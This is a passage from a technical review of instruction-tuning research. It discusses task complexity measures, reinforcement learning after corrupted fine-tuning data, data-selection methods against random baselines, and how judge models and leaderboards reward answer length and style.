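By this point the two sides were partly arguing about different claims. One side showed that a few examples take a model a long way, and the other that more examples take it further. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give the dispute a common measure. They ask how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score:

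$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\delta$ is the target score, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $P_\theta$ is a computer program $P$ that can use those weights. The formula gives the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target. Without a model, a program that solved 90% of grade-school word problems would have to include the necessary knowledge of English and arithmetic, and would presumably be very long. With a good model, a short prompt might be enough. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that are complex on their own have low complexity once a pretrained model is available.

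Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and recorded the length and score of each, which gives an upper limit on the complexity. The programs contained prompts, examples for fine-tuning, or small sets of added weights. The researchers compressed the prompts and examples using the model's own predictions, so text that the model predicted well took up very little space. With this kind of compression, a token to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is one bit for a probability of one half and two bits for one quarter.

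Some of the programs were very short. On GSM8K, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on their own. A program of 4,358 bits, the size of about 545 plain characters, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%, and one of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) raised it to 78.4%. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. By comparison, LIMA's 750,000 tokens would take up roughly 190 kilobytes at two bits each.

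LIMA's researchers and their critics can both be right, because the amount of information needed depends on the target score $\delta$. A small amount can be enough to reach 72%, while the last few points require much more. SmolLM3, the smallest model in the study, kept improving on GSM8K until programs reached about 6 gigabytes. The results are also consistent with URIAL, since prompts performed best among the shortest programs. Training examples performed best at middle lengths, and added weights performed best among the longest.

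Gudibande and colleagues' results also fit this account. Short instruction tuning has to rely on what the model's weights already contain, and general conversations add few of the specific facts needed to answer test questions.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measured how further training changes the curve. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After the developers' full post-training (everything after pretraining), programs longer than 10,000 bits barely improved the score. The researchers take this to mean that post-training makes abilities easier to reach. But SmolLM3's best score also rose after post-training, from 58.4% to 82.8%, so post-training seems to do more than make abilities easier to reach. Both models' post-training had included GSM8K's training problems, which could explain part of either effect.

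The new definition measures how much information a program adds, not whether that information concerns style. A random ten-digit telephone number takes about 33 bits, so 151 kilobytes could hold more than 30,000 of them, none of which would be a matter of style. The definition also doesn't specify how short a program or how high a score must be, and the researchers say they see no principled way to choose a limit. Their version can therefore describe the trade-off between length and score precisely, but almost no single result could refute it.

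### Reinforcement learning after wrong examples

If tuning mainly teaches a format, wrong examples in the right format should still be useful, as long as something else teaches correctness. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested this with OLMo-2-1B, a small base model, in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*. They put errors, such as a wrong operation or a missing step, into GSM8K's worked solutions and carried each error through the later calculations. They made 361 versions of the training set, varying the kind of error, its position and the share of examples affected.

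After tuning, the researchers applied reinforcement learning, using an automatic check of each answer instead of a reward model. They counted a test problem as solved if either of two attempts was correct.

| Tuning examples | After tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.00% |
| Correct GSM8K solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| GSM8K solutions, all corrupted | 13.80% | About 60% |
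| Eight wrong three-line sums | – | 69.30% |

The three-line sums had the right layout but nonsensical arithmetic, and one gave the sum of 655 and 115 as 26. Tuning on eight of them prepared the model for reinforcement learning better than tuning on thousands of correct solutions did. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the form from tuning and finds the reasoning during reinforcement learning. They suggest that the longer training on detailed solutions had narrowed the range of approaches the model later tried.

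The first part of that conclusion is well supported, since accuracy after tuning had almost no correlation with accuracy after reinforcement learning. The ranking at the top is less certain. Eight correct sums led to 60.93% accuracy, more than eight points below eight wrong ones, and there is no obvious reason why wrong arithmetic should be better. Training runs may differ by about that much anyway.

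Formatting may also partly explain the untuned model's low score, because the test accepted only answers in an exact format and the model's solutions were badly formatted. With 32 attempts per problem, the untuned model solved 80.1%, less than ten points behind the others. The experiment used one small model and one dataset, so it cannot show whether the same holds for harder problems. The result also doesn't help developers who have no automatic check for correctness, because the reinforcement learning depended on one. For most of what people ask an assistant, the training examples have to supply both form and content.

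### What would settle the question

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) frames the underlying issue as whether training makes behaviour that the model can already reach more likely or extends what the model can reach. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning could each do either. Good enough demonstrations may teach a model behaviour that it would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only amplify behaviour it could already produce.

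Researchers can test whether tuning added an ability or made an existing one more reliable by sampling the base model many times. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the tuned model solves it nine times in ten. This would look like a new ability to a user, but the base model could already solve the problem. Detecting this may take thousands of attempts, because 1,000 have only a 63% chance of including at least one success. Researchers would also have to read the reasoning, since a model can guess a short answer correctly. If the base model never produced a valid solution in thousands of attempts with a good prompt, but did after tuning on other problems, that would be strong evidence of a new ability.

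Testing whether instruction tuning teaches knowledge requires facts that pretraining could not have included. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* used 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's stated cutoff of March 2023. Before either model was taught these events, the base model answered 8 direct questions correctly, and a version tuned on older multi-step questions answered 32. Either some of the news was in the pretraining data or the tuned model was better at guessing. The paper reports that the tuned version also learned and used new facts better than the base model, but a cleaner test would use invented facts, or an open model such as Olmo whose pretraining data anyone can search.

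Neither test would measure how much uniform style contributes by itself. To measure that, developers would have to train copies of one base model on the same correct solutions written in one style and in many, and on wrong solutions written in one style and in many, with equal numbers of examples and training steps. They would repeat the comparison at 100, 1,000 and 100,000 examples and score the models on problems with checkable answers. If style is nearly all that tuning teaches, models trained on wrong solutions should score almost as well as those trained on correct ones, and scores should level off early as examples are added. The first prediction already fails for Misra and colleagues' corrupted examples when no reinforcement learning follows, at least for a small model doing arithmetic.

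## Whether quality, length, variety or chance explains the gains

Small selected training sets have sometimes produced better models than much larger ones, but a selected set usually differs in several ways from the set it is compared with, as LIMA's filtered and unfiltered answers did. Later studies selected examples by one property at a time. Some also trained models on random samples of the same size to test whether selection helped.

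### Grades from a model

The most direct way to select for quality is to grade every example and keep the best. *AlpaGasus* (2023) used ChatGPT to grade each of Alpaca's 52,000 examples from 1 to 5. A model trained with Alpaca's own settings on the roughly 9,000 examples that scored at least 4.5 followed instructions better than the model trained on the full set. Repeating the selection with Anthropic's Claude 2 as the grader left 8,000 examples. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these beat one trained on all 52,000 on three of four test sets. It also clearly beat a model trained on 8,000 random examples, so the gain did not come from using less data.

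An independent test had mixed results. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained three base models on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the highest grades. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, these examples produced higher scores than the full Alpaca set for Mistral-7B (4.91% against 3.42%) and Llama-2-13B (4.87% against 3.90%), and about the same score for Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, the full set produced higher scores for both Llama models.

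### The thousand longest answers

Zhao and colleagues proposed a simpler method of their own, which took the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses without checking their quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo had graded most of these 3.5, well below the AlpaGasus cutoff, so the two methods chose almost entirely different examples.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on each set, and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 compared the resulting models' answers to 1,030 prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each judge preferred one model. The rest were ties.

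| Other model's training data | Judge | Longest-answer model preferred | Other model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA, 1,000 examples | GPT-4 | 46.3 | 28.3 |
| LIMA, 1,000 examples | PaLM 2 | 47.0 | 26.1 |
| AlpaGasus, top 1,000 | GPT-4 | 67.7 | 15.8 |
| AlpaGasus, top 1,000 | PaLM 2 | 71.9 | 7.3 |
| Alpaca, all 52,000 | GPT-4 | 72.4 | 15.2 |
| Alpaca, all 52,000 | PaLM 2 | 78.1 | 6.7 |

The win over LIMA is the most surprising, because people had chosen LIMA's examples with great care. But when the base model was Llama-2-13B, GPT-4 preferred the LIMA model by 44.3% to 36.2%. Selecting by length also had little advantage over selecting by grade in Evol-Instruct, a set of 70,000 examples that ChatGPT had made by modifying simpler instructions. A model trained on the longest 1,000 examples beat one trained on the highest-graded 1,000 on three of five test sets, tied on one and lost on one.

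Judge models tend to rate longer answers higher, so Zhao and colleagues checked whether length explained their results. Length explains little of the win over LIMA, because the two models' answers averaged 225 and 212 tokens. It could matter much more in the comparisons with the models trained on Alpaca and AlpaGasus, whose answers averaged no more than 100 tokens. The researchers first prevented these two models from ending an answer before its 150th token. GPT-4 still chose the longest-answer model by wide margins, but this is a weak test, because a model that has to continue past its natural ending will probably ramble.

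A fairer test used Mistral-7B and controlled length through the prompt. The researchers told the Alpaca and AlpaGasus models how many paragraphs to write, and asked the longest-answer model to be brief when comparing it with AlpaGasus. At similar lengths, GPT-4 preferred the longest-answer model to the Alpaca model by 56.3% to 23.2%, and to the AlpaGasus model by 45.4% to 32.0%. Without these instructions, the results were 78.8% to 9.5% and 67.4% to 14.5%. Zhao and colleagues call their checks "conclusive evidence" that length bias does not explain their results. The longest-answer model stayed ahead, but matching the lengths cut its lead over Alpaca by about half and its lead over AlpaGasus by about three-quarters.

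The researchers also collected 425 human judgments, telling the raters to ignore length. The raters preferred the longest-answer model to the one trained on all of Alpaca 71.0% of the time. The researchers did not collect human comparisons with LIMA or AlpaGasus.

On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the untuned Llama-2-7B averaged 53.1%. Training on the longest answers raised this to 54.1%, AlpaGasus to 54.4% and LIMA's hand-picked examples to 55.9%. Choosing by length did not lower the average, although the MMLU score fell slightly from 46.6% to 45.7%.

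Length cannot fully explain the gains, even in judged comparisons, since LIMA's training responses are twice as long as the longest 1,000 in Alpaca. When GPT-3.5 Turbo criticised each of these 1,000 Alpaca responses and wrote a better version, the AlpacaEval score of the tuned Llama-2-7B nearly doubled, from 3.16% to 6.00%, although the model's own answers became slightly shorter. Its average on the four benchmarks rose to 56.4%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which features of a dataset matter most.

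### More kinds of request

Variety is a property of a whole dataset, so grading or measuring one example at a time cannot detect it. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, isolated its effect by training small models on a simple task, applying a replacement rule to a string of letters. If the rule is "replace aa with bac" and the string is "caaba", the correct output is "cbacba". Each training set had a million examples, but the number of different rules varied. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules failed on new rules, even though they had seen thousands of examples of each training rule. Models trained on more than 1,000 rules applied new ones successfully.

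The rules also had to differ in kind. Models trained only on highly regular patterns, such as strings in which every letter appears several times in a row, did not learn to apply less regular rules. This evidence is unusually clean because the amount of data was constant and the answers had essentially no style. But the models learned the task from scratch, whereas a pretrained model has already seen many kinds of request, so the threshold of several hundred does not carry over to real assistants.

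Zhang and colleagues also tested variety on real data. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a base model for programming, on coding problems and replaced some of these with general requests from Alpaca. The table gives the average score on four versions of two programming tests.

| Coding examples | Alpaca examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 64.2 |
| 18,000 | 2,000 | 67.1 |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 64.5 |
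| 75,000 | 0 | 66.4 |

Replacing a tenth of the coding problems with general requests helped more than adding 55,000 further coding problems. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages, because only one of the two tests improved. The HumanEval score rose from 62.2% to 68.3%, or ten more problems out of 164, while the MBPP score fell slightly from 75.7% to 75.4%. However, a second programming model, CodeQwen-7B, also improved when a tenth of its training examples came from Alpaca (from 65.4 to 68.1), though it gained much less when a fifth did (66.0).

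In a similar experiment with a general model, Mistral-7B, the researchers started with 20,000 training problems in mathematics, programming and logic. They then replaced half of them with examples from OpenOrca, a broad set with GPT-written answers. This raised the score from 25.3 to 43.9 on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. The average on the other tests rose only from 47.3 to 49.0. The new examples differed from the old in authorship and style as well as subject, so the gain may not have come from variety alone.

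### Comparison with random draws

A selection method can look successful simply because any few thousand examples would have done well. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* by comparing six methods with random selection. Their pools were OpenHermes 2.5, which has a million examples from 16 sources, and about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. They selected 10,000 examples with each method, made five random draws of the same size, and trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on every set. They left out methods that need an outside grader, such as AlpaGasus, because grading a million examples costs too much.

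One of the six, Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD), selects examples that the model finds hard:

$$\mathrm{IFD} = \frac{\text{loss on the answer, given the question}}{\text{loss on the answer alone}}$$

An example's Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD) score is a model's average loss on the answer with the question, divided by its average loss without it. Losses of 1.5 and 2.0, for instance, give a score of 0.75. A score near 1 means that the question hardly helps the model predict the answer, which supposedly makes the example more useful for training. In practice, the score depends heavily on length. In the examples selected from OpenHermes by IFD, the instructions averaged only 42 tokens.

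None of the six methods was significantly better than the random draws, and the lowest p-value was 0.30. The test was not very sensitive, because it pooled scores from benchmarks as different as programming and general knowledge. Scores often differed by tens of points between benchmarks, so an improvement of one or two points would be hard to detect.

The average scores are better evidence. Six methods, two pools and two models make 24 comparisons. The method beat the best of the five random draws in five of these and did worse than the worst draw in ten. A method no better than random selection would beat the best of five draws about one time in six, or four times in 24. Llama-3-8B's average score also ranged from 51.6 to 54.0 across the five random draws from OpenHermes, so a study with only one random baseline could easily mistake luck for a benefit of selection.

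Xia and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than quality. Their main evidence is that quality-based methods usually improved when the researchers sorted the pool into clusters of similar requests and selected from every cluster. For the method that picked examples with the highest loss, this raised Llama-3-8B's average score from 47.6 to 52.5. But that only matched a random draw, which already preserves the pool's variety. The result shows that selecting narrowly hurts performance, but not that adding more variety than the pool already has would help.

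Choosing the longest examples from each cluster did better than the six methods in this study. It gave Llama-3-8B average benchmark scores of 56.2 with examples from OpenHermes and 55.5 with examples from WildChat, above every random draw. Software checks the answers on these benchmarks, so a judge's preference for long answers cannot explain the gain. With Qwen2-7B, the same method scored within the range of the random draws.

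Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, included AlpaGasus and the longest-answer method in their comparison. They trained LLaMA-7B on selections of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples from four datasets. On AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, DEITA was the only one of four methods that consistently beat random selection. DEITA scores examples for quality but skips any that are too similar to those already selected. A method based on IFD was the best choice for selecting 5,000 examples from Dolly and the worst for selecting 10,000. The rankings also changed with the benchmark, and on one benchmark training on the full dataset was consistently best.

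Diddee and Ippolito also drew random examples from those that none of the selection methods had chosen, and these usually gave the worst results. The methods therefore found some useful examples, but an ordinary random sample contained enough of them to do nearly as well. Selection could also cost more than it saved, since scoring all of Alpaca cost about $34 with DEITA and $111 with the IFD method, while training on the whole dataset cost about $16.

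### Similarity to the intended task

A larger study, *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found a method that did beat random selection. The researchers chose from the 5.8 million examples in the unfiltered sources of Tülu 2, an open instruction-tuned model. Their best method, RDS+, selects training examples that resemble a few sample questions from the task the model will perform.

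It relies on hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes at each token from that token and everything before it. RDS+ runs each training example through a base model and averages the hidden states $h_i$ from the last layer:

$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{L} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \cdots + L}$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $e$ is the summary of the example. In a four-token text, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Later tokens count for more because their hidden states reflect more of the text. RDS+ summarises the sample questions and their answers in the same way, then measures how close each training example's summary is in direction to each sample's. It cycles through the samples, selecting the most similar remaining training example for each, until the set is large enough.

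The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on the selections and averaged its scores on seven tests. They tried both a separate selection of 10,000 examples for each test and a single selection of 326,000 examples for all seven. A "balanced" random draw takes the same number of examples from each source, as far as possible.

| Selection method | 10,000 per test | 326,000 for all tests |
|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 50.5 | 50.9 |
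| Similarity by a separate model (GTR) | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| Similarity by a separate model (NV-Embed) | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Random, balanced | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Random, unbalanced | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| IFD | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Highest loss | 30.4 | 36.6 |

RDS+ also beat the mixture that Tülu 2's developers put together by hand, which scored 49.5. RDS+ did better with a larger pool to choose from, whereas IFD did worse with 5.8 million examples than with 200,000. The advantage of RDS+ was smaller on Tülu 3's pool with a newer base model, where it scored 76.1 against 74.7 for a balanced random draw.

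RDS+ used between 8 and 500 sample questions from each test, which random selection did not, so comparing the two does not measure the quality of the chosen examples alone. Ivison and colleagues also ran RDS+ with samples from Arena Hard, a separate set of difficult requests. This worked nearly as well on the Tülu 2 pool (50.4), and they suggest that a good set of samples can prepare a model for unseen tasks. But on the Tülu 3 pool it scored 67.3, more than seven points below random selection, so a developer who does not know what users will ask can't rely on the method.

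### How much of an example is answer

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four simple measures of an example: its total length, the rarity of the words in its answer, the similarity in meaning between prompt and answer, and the response ratio (answer length divided by prompt length).

For each measure, the researchers sorted the examples from lowest to highest and split the list into three parts with equal numbers of tokens. If each part had the same number of examples instead, the part with long examples would have contained far more text, and its model would have received more training. With equal tokens, a part with 50-token examples has ten times as many examples as one with 500-token examples, but training on either takes about the same amount of compute. The researchers trained a separate model on each part, using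 two base models and two collections of research tasks, for a total of 48 runs.

The response ratio was the most reliable predictor of how well the trained model predicted held-out answers. Similarity between prompt and answer also looked useful at first, but on one collection, FLAN, the middle third by similarity did better than the top third. The middle third contained 49% of the examples with the highest response ratios, and it lost its advantage when the researchers removed those examples and sorted the rest again. Removing the examples with the highest similarity barely changed the results for response ratio, so similarity was apparently a proxy for response ratio.

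The response ratio would matter under this design because models learn mainly from predicting the answer, and equal numbers of total tokens can include very different numbers of answer tokens. In FLAN's top third, the median prompt was 44 tokens long and the median answer about 25. In the other two thirds, the median prompt was about 114 tokens and the median answer about 3. Models trained on the top third therefore had far more answer text to learn from for the same number of total tokens. That is useful to a developer with a fixed token budget, but it doesn't mean that models learn more per token from long answers than from short ones.

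Even the "long" answers here were mostly a sentence or two, so the finding is little evidence about the several-hundred-token responses in LIMA. The researchers also trained each model only once. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded the models' written answers, the score ranges for the three parts overlapped heavily, although the top third by response ratio tended to score towards the higher end.

### Two uses of "high quality"

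Researchers use the term "high quality" both when choosing which examples to keep from a source and when choosing which sources to use. Alpaca's responses all come from one model, so the AlpaGasus result and the comparison of grades with length as selection criteria concern the choice of examples. Diddee and Ippolito also studied the choice of examples, drawing from one dataset at a time. They found gains in some settings, but these rarely held when the base model, dataset size or benchmark changed.

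Training on the longest Alpaca answers gave better results than training on LIMA. This comparison concerns the choice of source, because Alpaca's answers came from one model and LIMA's came mostly from public forums. It cannot show that LIMA's researchers would have done better to choose the longest forum posts. Only-IF's mixtures of coding problems and general requests also concern the choice of source. Alpaca's examples improved a programming model because they supplied something that its coding problems lacked, even though AlpaGasus would discard most of them.

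The two random baselines in Ivison and colleagues' study show how much the choice of source can matter by itself. FLAN and OpenOrca supply most of the Tülu 2 pool, so an unbalanced random sample comes almost entirely from those two. Taking equal numbers from each source raised the average score from 44.5 to 47.5 without inspecting any examples. RDS+ added another 3.4 points, partly by changing the mix again, since it selected more worked reasoning for mathematics and more code for programming. On the Tülu 3 pool, balancing the sources made almost no difference.

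Both kinds of quality depend on the test. In the same experiment, the model trained on the 326,000 examples selected by IFD scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, compared with 45.6 for RDS+. On SQuAD, where answers are short and come from a passage, it scored 17.0, compared with 89.0 for RDS+. IFD tended to select ShareGPT's chatbot conversations, which prepare a model well for open-ended chat but poorly for answering in a few words.

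## How datasets are compared and what judges reward

A dataset can come first on one test and near the bottom on another, so the choice of test may decide which dataset looks better. In most comparisons, researchers tune a separate copy of one base model on each dataset with the same settings, then give every copy the same tests. They keep the base model fixed because it has a large effect on scores. When Wang and colleagues tuned four base models of about seven billion parameters on the same data, the average score ranged from 22.2 with OPT to 45.7 with Llama 2. This gap is slightly larger than the one between the best and worst of the twelve datasets they tried on a single base model.

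### What each kind of test measures

Some tests have answers that software can check, such as multiple-choice questions, arithmetic and programming problems. They catch errors that a reader would miss, and anyone can repeat them. But they don't measure whether an explanation is clear or a letter is tactful, and they can penalise style by accident. Many question-answering tests measure how far the words of an answer overlap with a reference answer, using a score called F1:

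$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1. The answer "That would be Paris" has an $R$ of 1 but a $P$ of 0.25, so it scores 0.4. A wordy model can therefore lose more than half its marks even if all its answers are correct.

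A judge model can grade responses to prompts that have no single right answer. It usually compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. This is quick and cheap, but the judge's choice depends on correctness, detail, tone and layout in unknown proportions, and the model may be unable to answer the prompt correctly itself.

Human ratings are the best evidence of what people like, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Raters also often don't check facts. Crowd workers, for example, gave high ratings to models that had copied ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy. Specialists can find such errors, but few studies can afford to hire many specialists.

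### Twelve datasets on one base model

Wang and colleagues used all three kinds of test in the first Tülu study. They tuned LLaMA-13B on each of twelve datasets and on two mixtures. The human mixture combined FLAN V2, Dolly, OpenAssistant and a chain-of-thought set of research questions with worked reasoning. The larger mixture added GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT, whose responses come largely from OpenAI's models.

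The table gives scores for knowledge (MMLU), school maths (GSM8K), questions in eleven languages (TyDiQA) and programming (HumanEval). In the judge column, GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 805 prompts with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The published average covers these four tests, the judge's score and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The last column leaves out the judge's score.

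| Training data | MMLU | GSM8K | TyDiQA | HumanEval | Judge | Published average | Average without judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.3 | 14.5 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – | – | 33.6 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 49.7 | 4.0 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 | 20.9 | 24.3 |
| Chain-of-thought | 44.2 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 | 33.9 | 39.5 |
| FLAN V2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 29.8 | 35.1 |
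| Dolly | 45.6 | 18.0 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 13.7 | 30.5 | 33.9 |
| OpenAssistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 36.9 | 32.6 |
| Self-Instruct | 30.4 | 11.0 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 21.8 | 25.2 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 46.4 | 8.0 | 40.9 | 23.9 | 8.4 | 26.9 | 30.6 |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 | 29.0 | 30.4 |
| Code-Alpaca | 42.5 | 13.5 | 38.9 | 34.2 | 15.8 | 30.1 | 32.9 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 | 37.6 | 32.5 |
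| Baize | 43.7 | 10.0 | 33.6 | 28.7 | 21.9 | 29.4 | 30.9 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 | 42.0 | 36.3 |
| Human mixture | 50.2 | 38.5 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 | 39.2 | 40.1 |
| Human and GPT mixture | 49.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 | 45.2 | 42.9 |

The judge preferred the OpenAssistant model's answers on 58.1% of prompts and the chain-of-thought model's on only 6.0%. The order reversed on school maths, where the chain-of-thought model scored 40.0 and the OpenAssistant model 15.0. The OpenAssistant model solved one more of the 200 problems than the untuned base model.

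Which single dataset comes first overall also depends on the judge's score. ShareGPT has the best published average, well ahead of the chain-of-thought set, but when the judge's score is excluded, the chain-of-thought set leads by 39.5 to 36.3. OpenAssistant and GPT4-Alpaca, which come next after ShareGPT in the published average, then fall slightly below the untuned model.

Nearly half the datasets lowered the TyDiQA score by about ten points or more, and GPT4-Alpaca lowered it by almost twenty. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mostly English text made the model lose some of its ability in other languages. But the five datasets with the largest drops all teach the model to answer like a chatbot, and TyDiQA uses the F1 score, which penalizes extra words. Wordier answers could therefore explain part of the loss.

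The second mixture contains everything in the first and is about twice as large, so the published averages of 39.2 and 45.2 don't by themselves show that model-written text improves on human text. Without the judge's scores, the second mixture's lead shrinks from 6.0 points to 2.9. Most of the remaining lead comes from programming, which Code-Alpaca covers directly. On the other four checkable tests, the first mixture averages 43.8 and the second 44.7.

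### Unique words and eighteen experts

Wang and colleagues then looked for what the judge, GPT-4, was rewarding. They counted the distinct tokens in each model's answers. Across the models, this count had a correlation of 0.96 with GPT-4's win rates. They also built a dummy judge that always chose the answer with more distinct tokens. Its win rates accounted for 91% of the variation in GPT-4's.

They do not believe that GPT-4 merely counts tokens, and the correlation cannot show that it does, because an answer that covers more of a question also tends to use more different words. Still, a researcher could have predicted GPT-4's ranking of these datasets quite well from token counts, without checking the answers for accuracy.

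Eighteen experts did the human evaluation. All had at least a bachelor's degree and were either researchers at Ai2 or students at the University of Washington. They compared pairs of answers to 332 prompts and could use Google to check them. They first decided whether each answer was acceptable, meaning it did what the prompt asked, had no significant errors and did not repeat itself. They then chose the more helpful of the two.

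The acceptability question was valuable. GPT-4 gave a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the larger mixture a higher win rate (48.6%) than a 65-billion-parameter model trained on the human mixture (43.4%), but the experts found the 65-billion-parameter model's answers acceptable more often. Its answers were apparently plainer but more often right. The experts also agreed with one another more on acceptability (84%) than on which answer was better (72%, counting half a point when only one of them declared a tie).

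### The same reversal with LIMA

Jha and colleagues saw the same reversal. Models trained on LIMA did better with GPT-4 as the judge, while models trained on MosaicML's much larger sets of short factual questions and research tasks did better on benchmarks. With the 30-billion-parameter base model, GPT-4 preferred the LIMA model's answers over those of a model trained on all 56,200 examples 60.7% of the time, and over those of a model trained on 1,000 of them 79.5% of the time. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the preference over the full set fell to 54.7%, which is close to what chance could produce with 300 prompts.

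The prompts came from LIMA's own test set, which would favour LIMA. When Jha and colleagues replaced them with prompts from the larger set's test data, GPT-4 still preferred the LIMA models, whose answers were longer and often used bullet points. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4 may simply prefer longer answers, and they did not compare the lengths of winning and losing answers. Because of the cost, they trained each model only once, so they could not measure how much results varied between runs.

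A developer who looked only at benchmark scores, or only at GPT-4's preferences, would have had no reason to combine LIMA with the benchmark-style examples. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on LIMA and 5,000 of those examples had benchmark scores close to those from the full benchmark-style set, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to the LIMA model's 65.1% of the time. At 30 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred the combined model's answers 46.7% of the time, roughly a tie.

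### Correcting for length

Judges' preference for long answers is the easiest bias to measure, because a researcher can change the length of a model's answers without changing the model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked a version of GPT-4 to answer AlpacaEval's 805 prompts either in as much detail as possible or as concisely as possible. When the judge compared these answers with the same model's ordinary ones, the win rate was 64.3% for the detailed answers and 22.9% for the concise ones. A one-sentence instruction about length therefore moved the win rate by over 40 points, more than most differences between datasets.

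Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fit the judge's choices with a formula that has separate terms for the models, the length and the prompt:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $m$ is the model under test and $b$ is the baseline model. The $\theta$ terms represent the two models' general quality. The lengths of the two answers are $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and $\phi$ measures how strongly length influences the judge. The tanh function flattens out, so a very long answer gains little more than a fairly long one. The last term accounts for prompts that suit one model better than the other.

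Suppose the two models are equally good, the prompt favours neither, $\phi$ is 1, and the tested model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. The tanh is then 0.76, and the formula gives the tested model a 68% chance of winning. Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, which lowers the chance to 50%. They do this for every prompt and average the results. In their experiment with GPT-4, the correction narrowed the range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%.

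Correcting for answer length also changes how two models trained on OpenAssistant data compare. Guanaco-13B originally had a win rate of 3.5% and a Pythia-12B model had 1.8%, but Guanaco's answers were more than twice as long. After the correction, the Pythia model had 3.3% and Guanaco had 3.0%. These rates are all tiny, but Guanaco fell twelve places on the leaderboard.

The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on public votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. With only 38 models, the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Agreement with public votes also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because voters like long answers too. Developers can also exploit the correction. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and kept only the best at full length, the formula attributed the losses to brevity, which raised the win rate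 from 3.7% to 25.9%. A safeguard they added lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the original figure.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The organisers then use these votes to rate each model with the Bradley–Terry formula.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that created the site, added terms for style to this formula:

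$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right)$$

The $\beta$ terms are the two models' ratings. Each $z_k$ measures how much the answers differ in one style feature (length, or the number of headings, lists or bold passages), and $\gamma_k$ measures how much that feature affects votes. For length, $z$ is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by the sum of their lengths, then rescaled so that different features are comparable. Before rescaling, a 20-token gap gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

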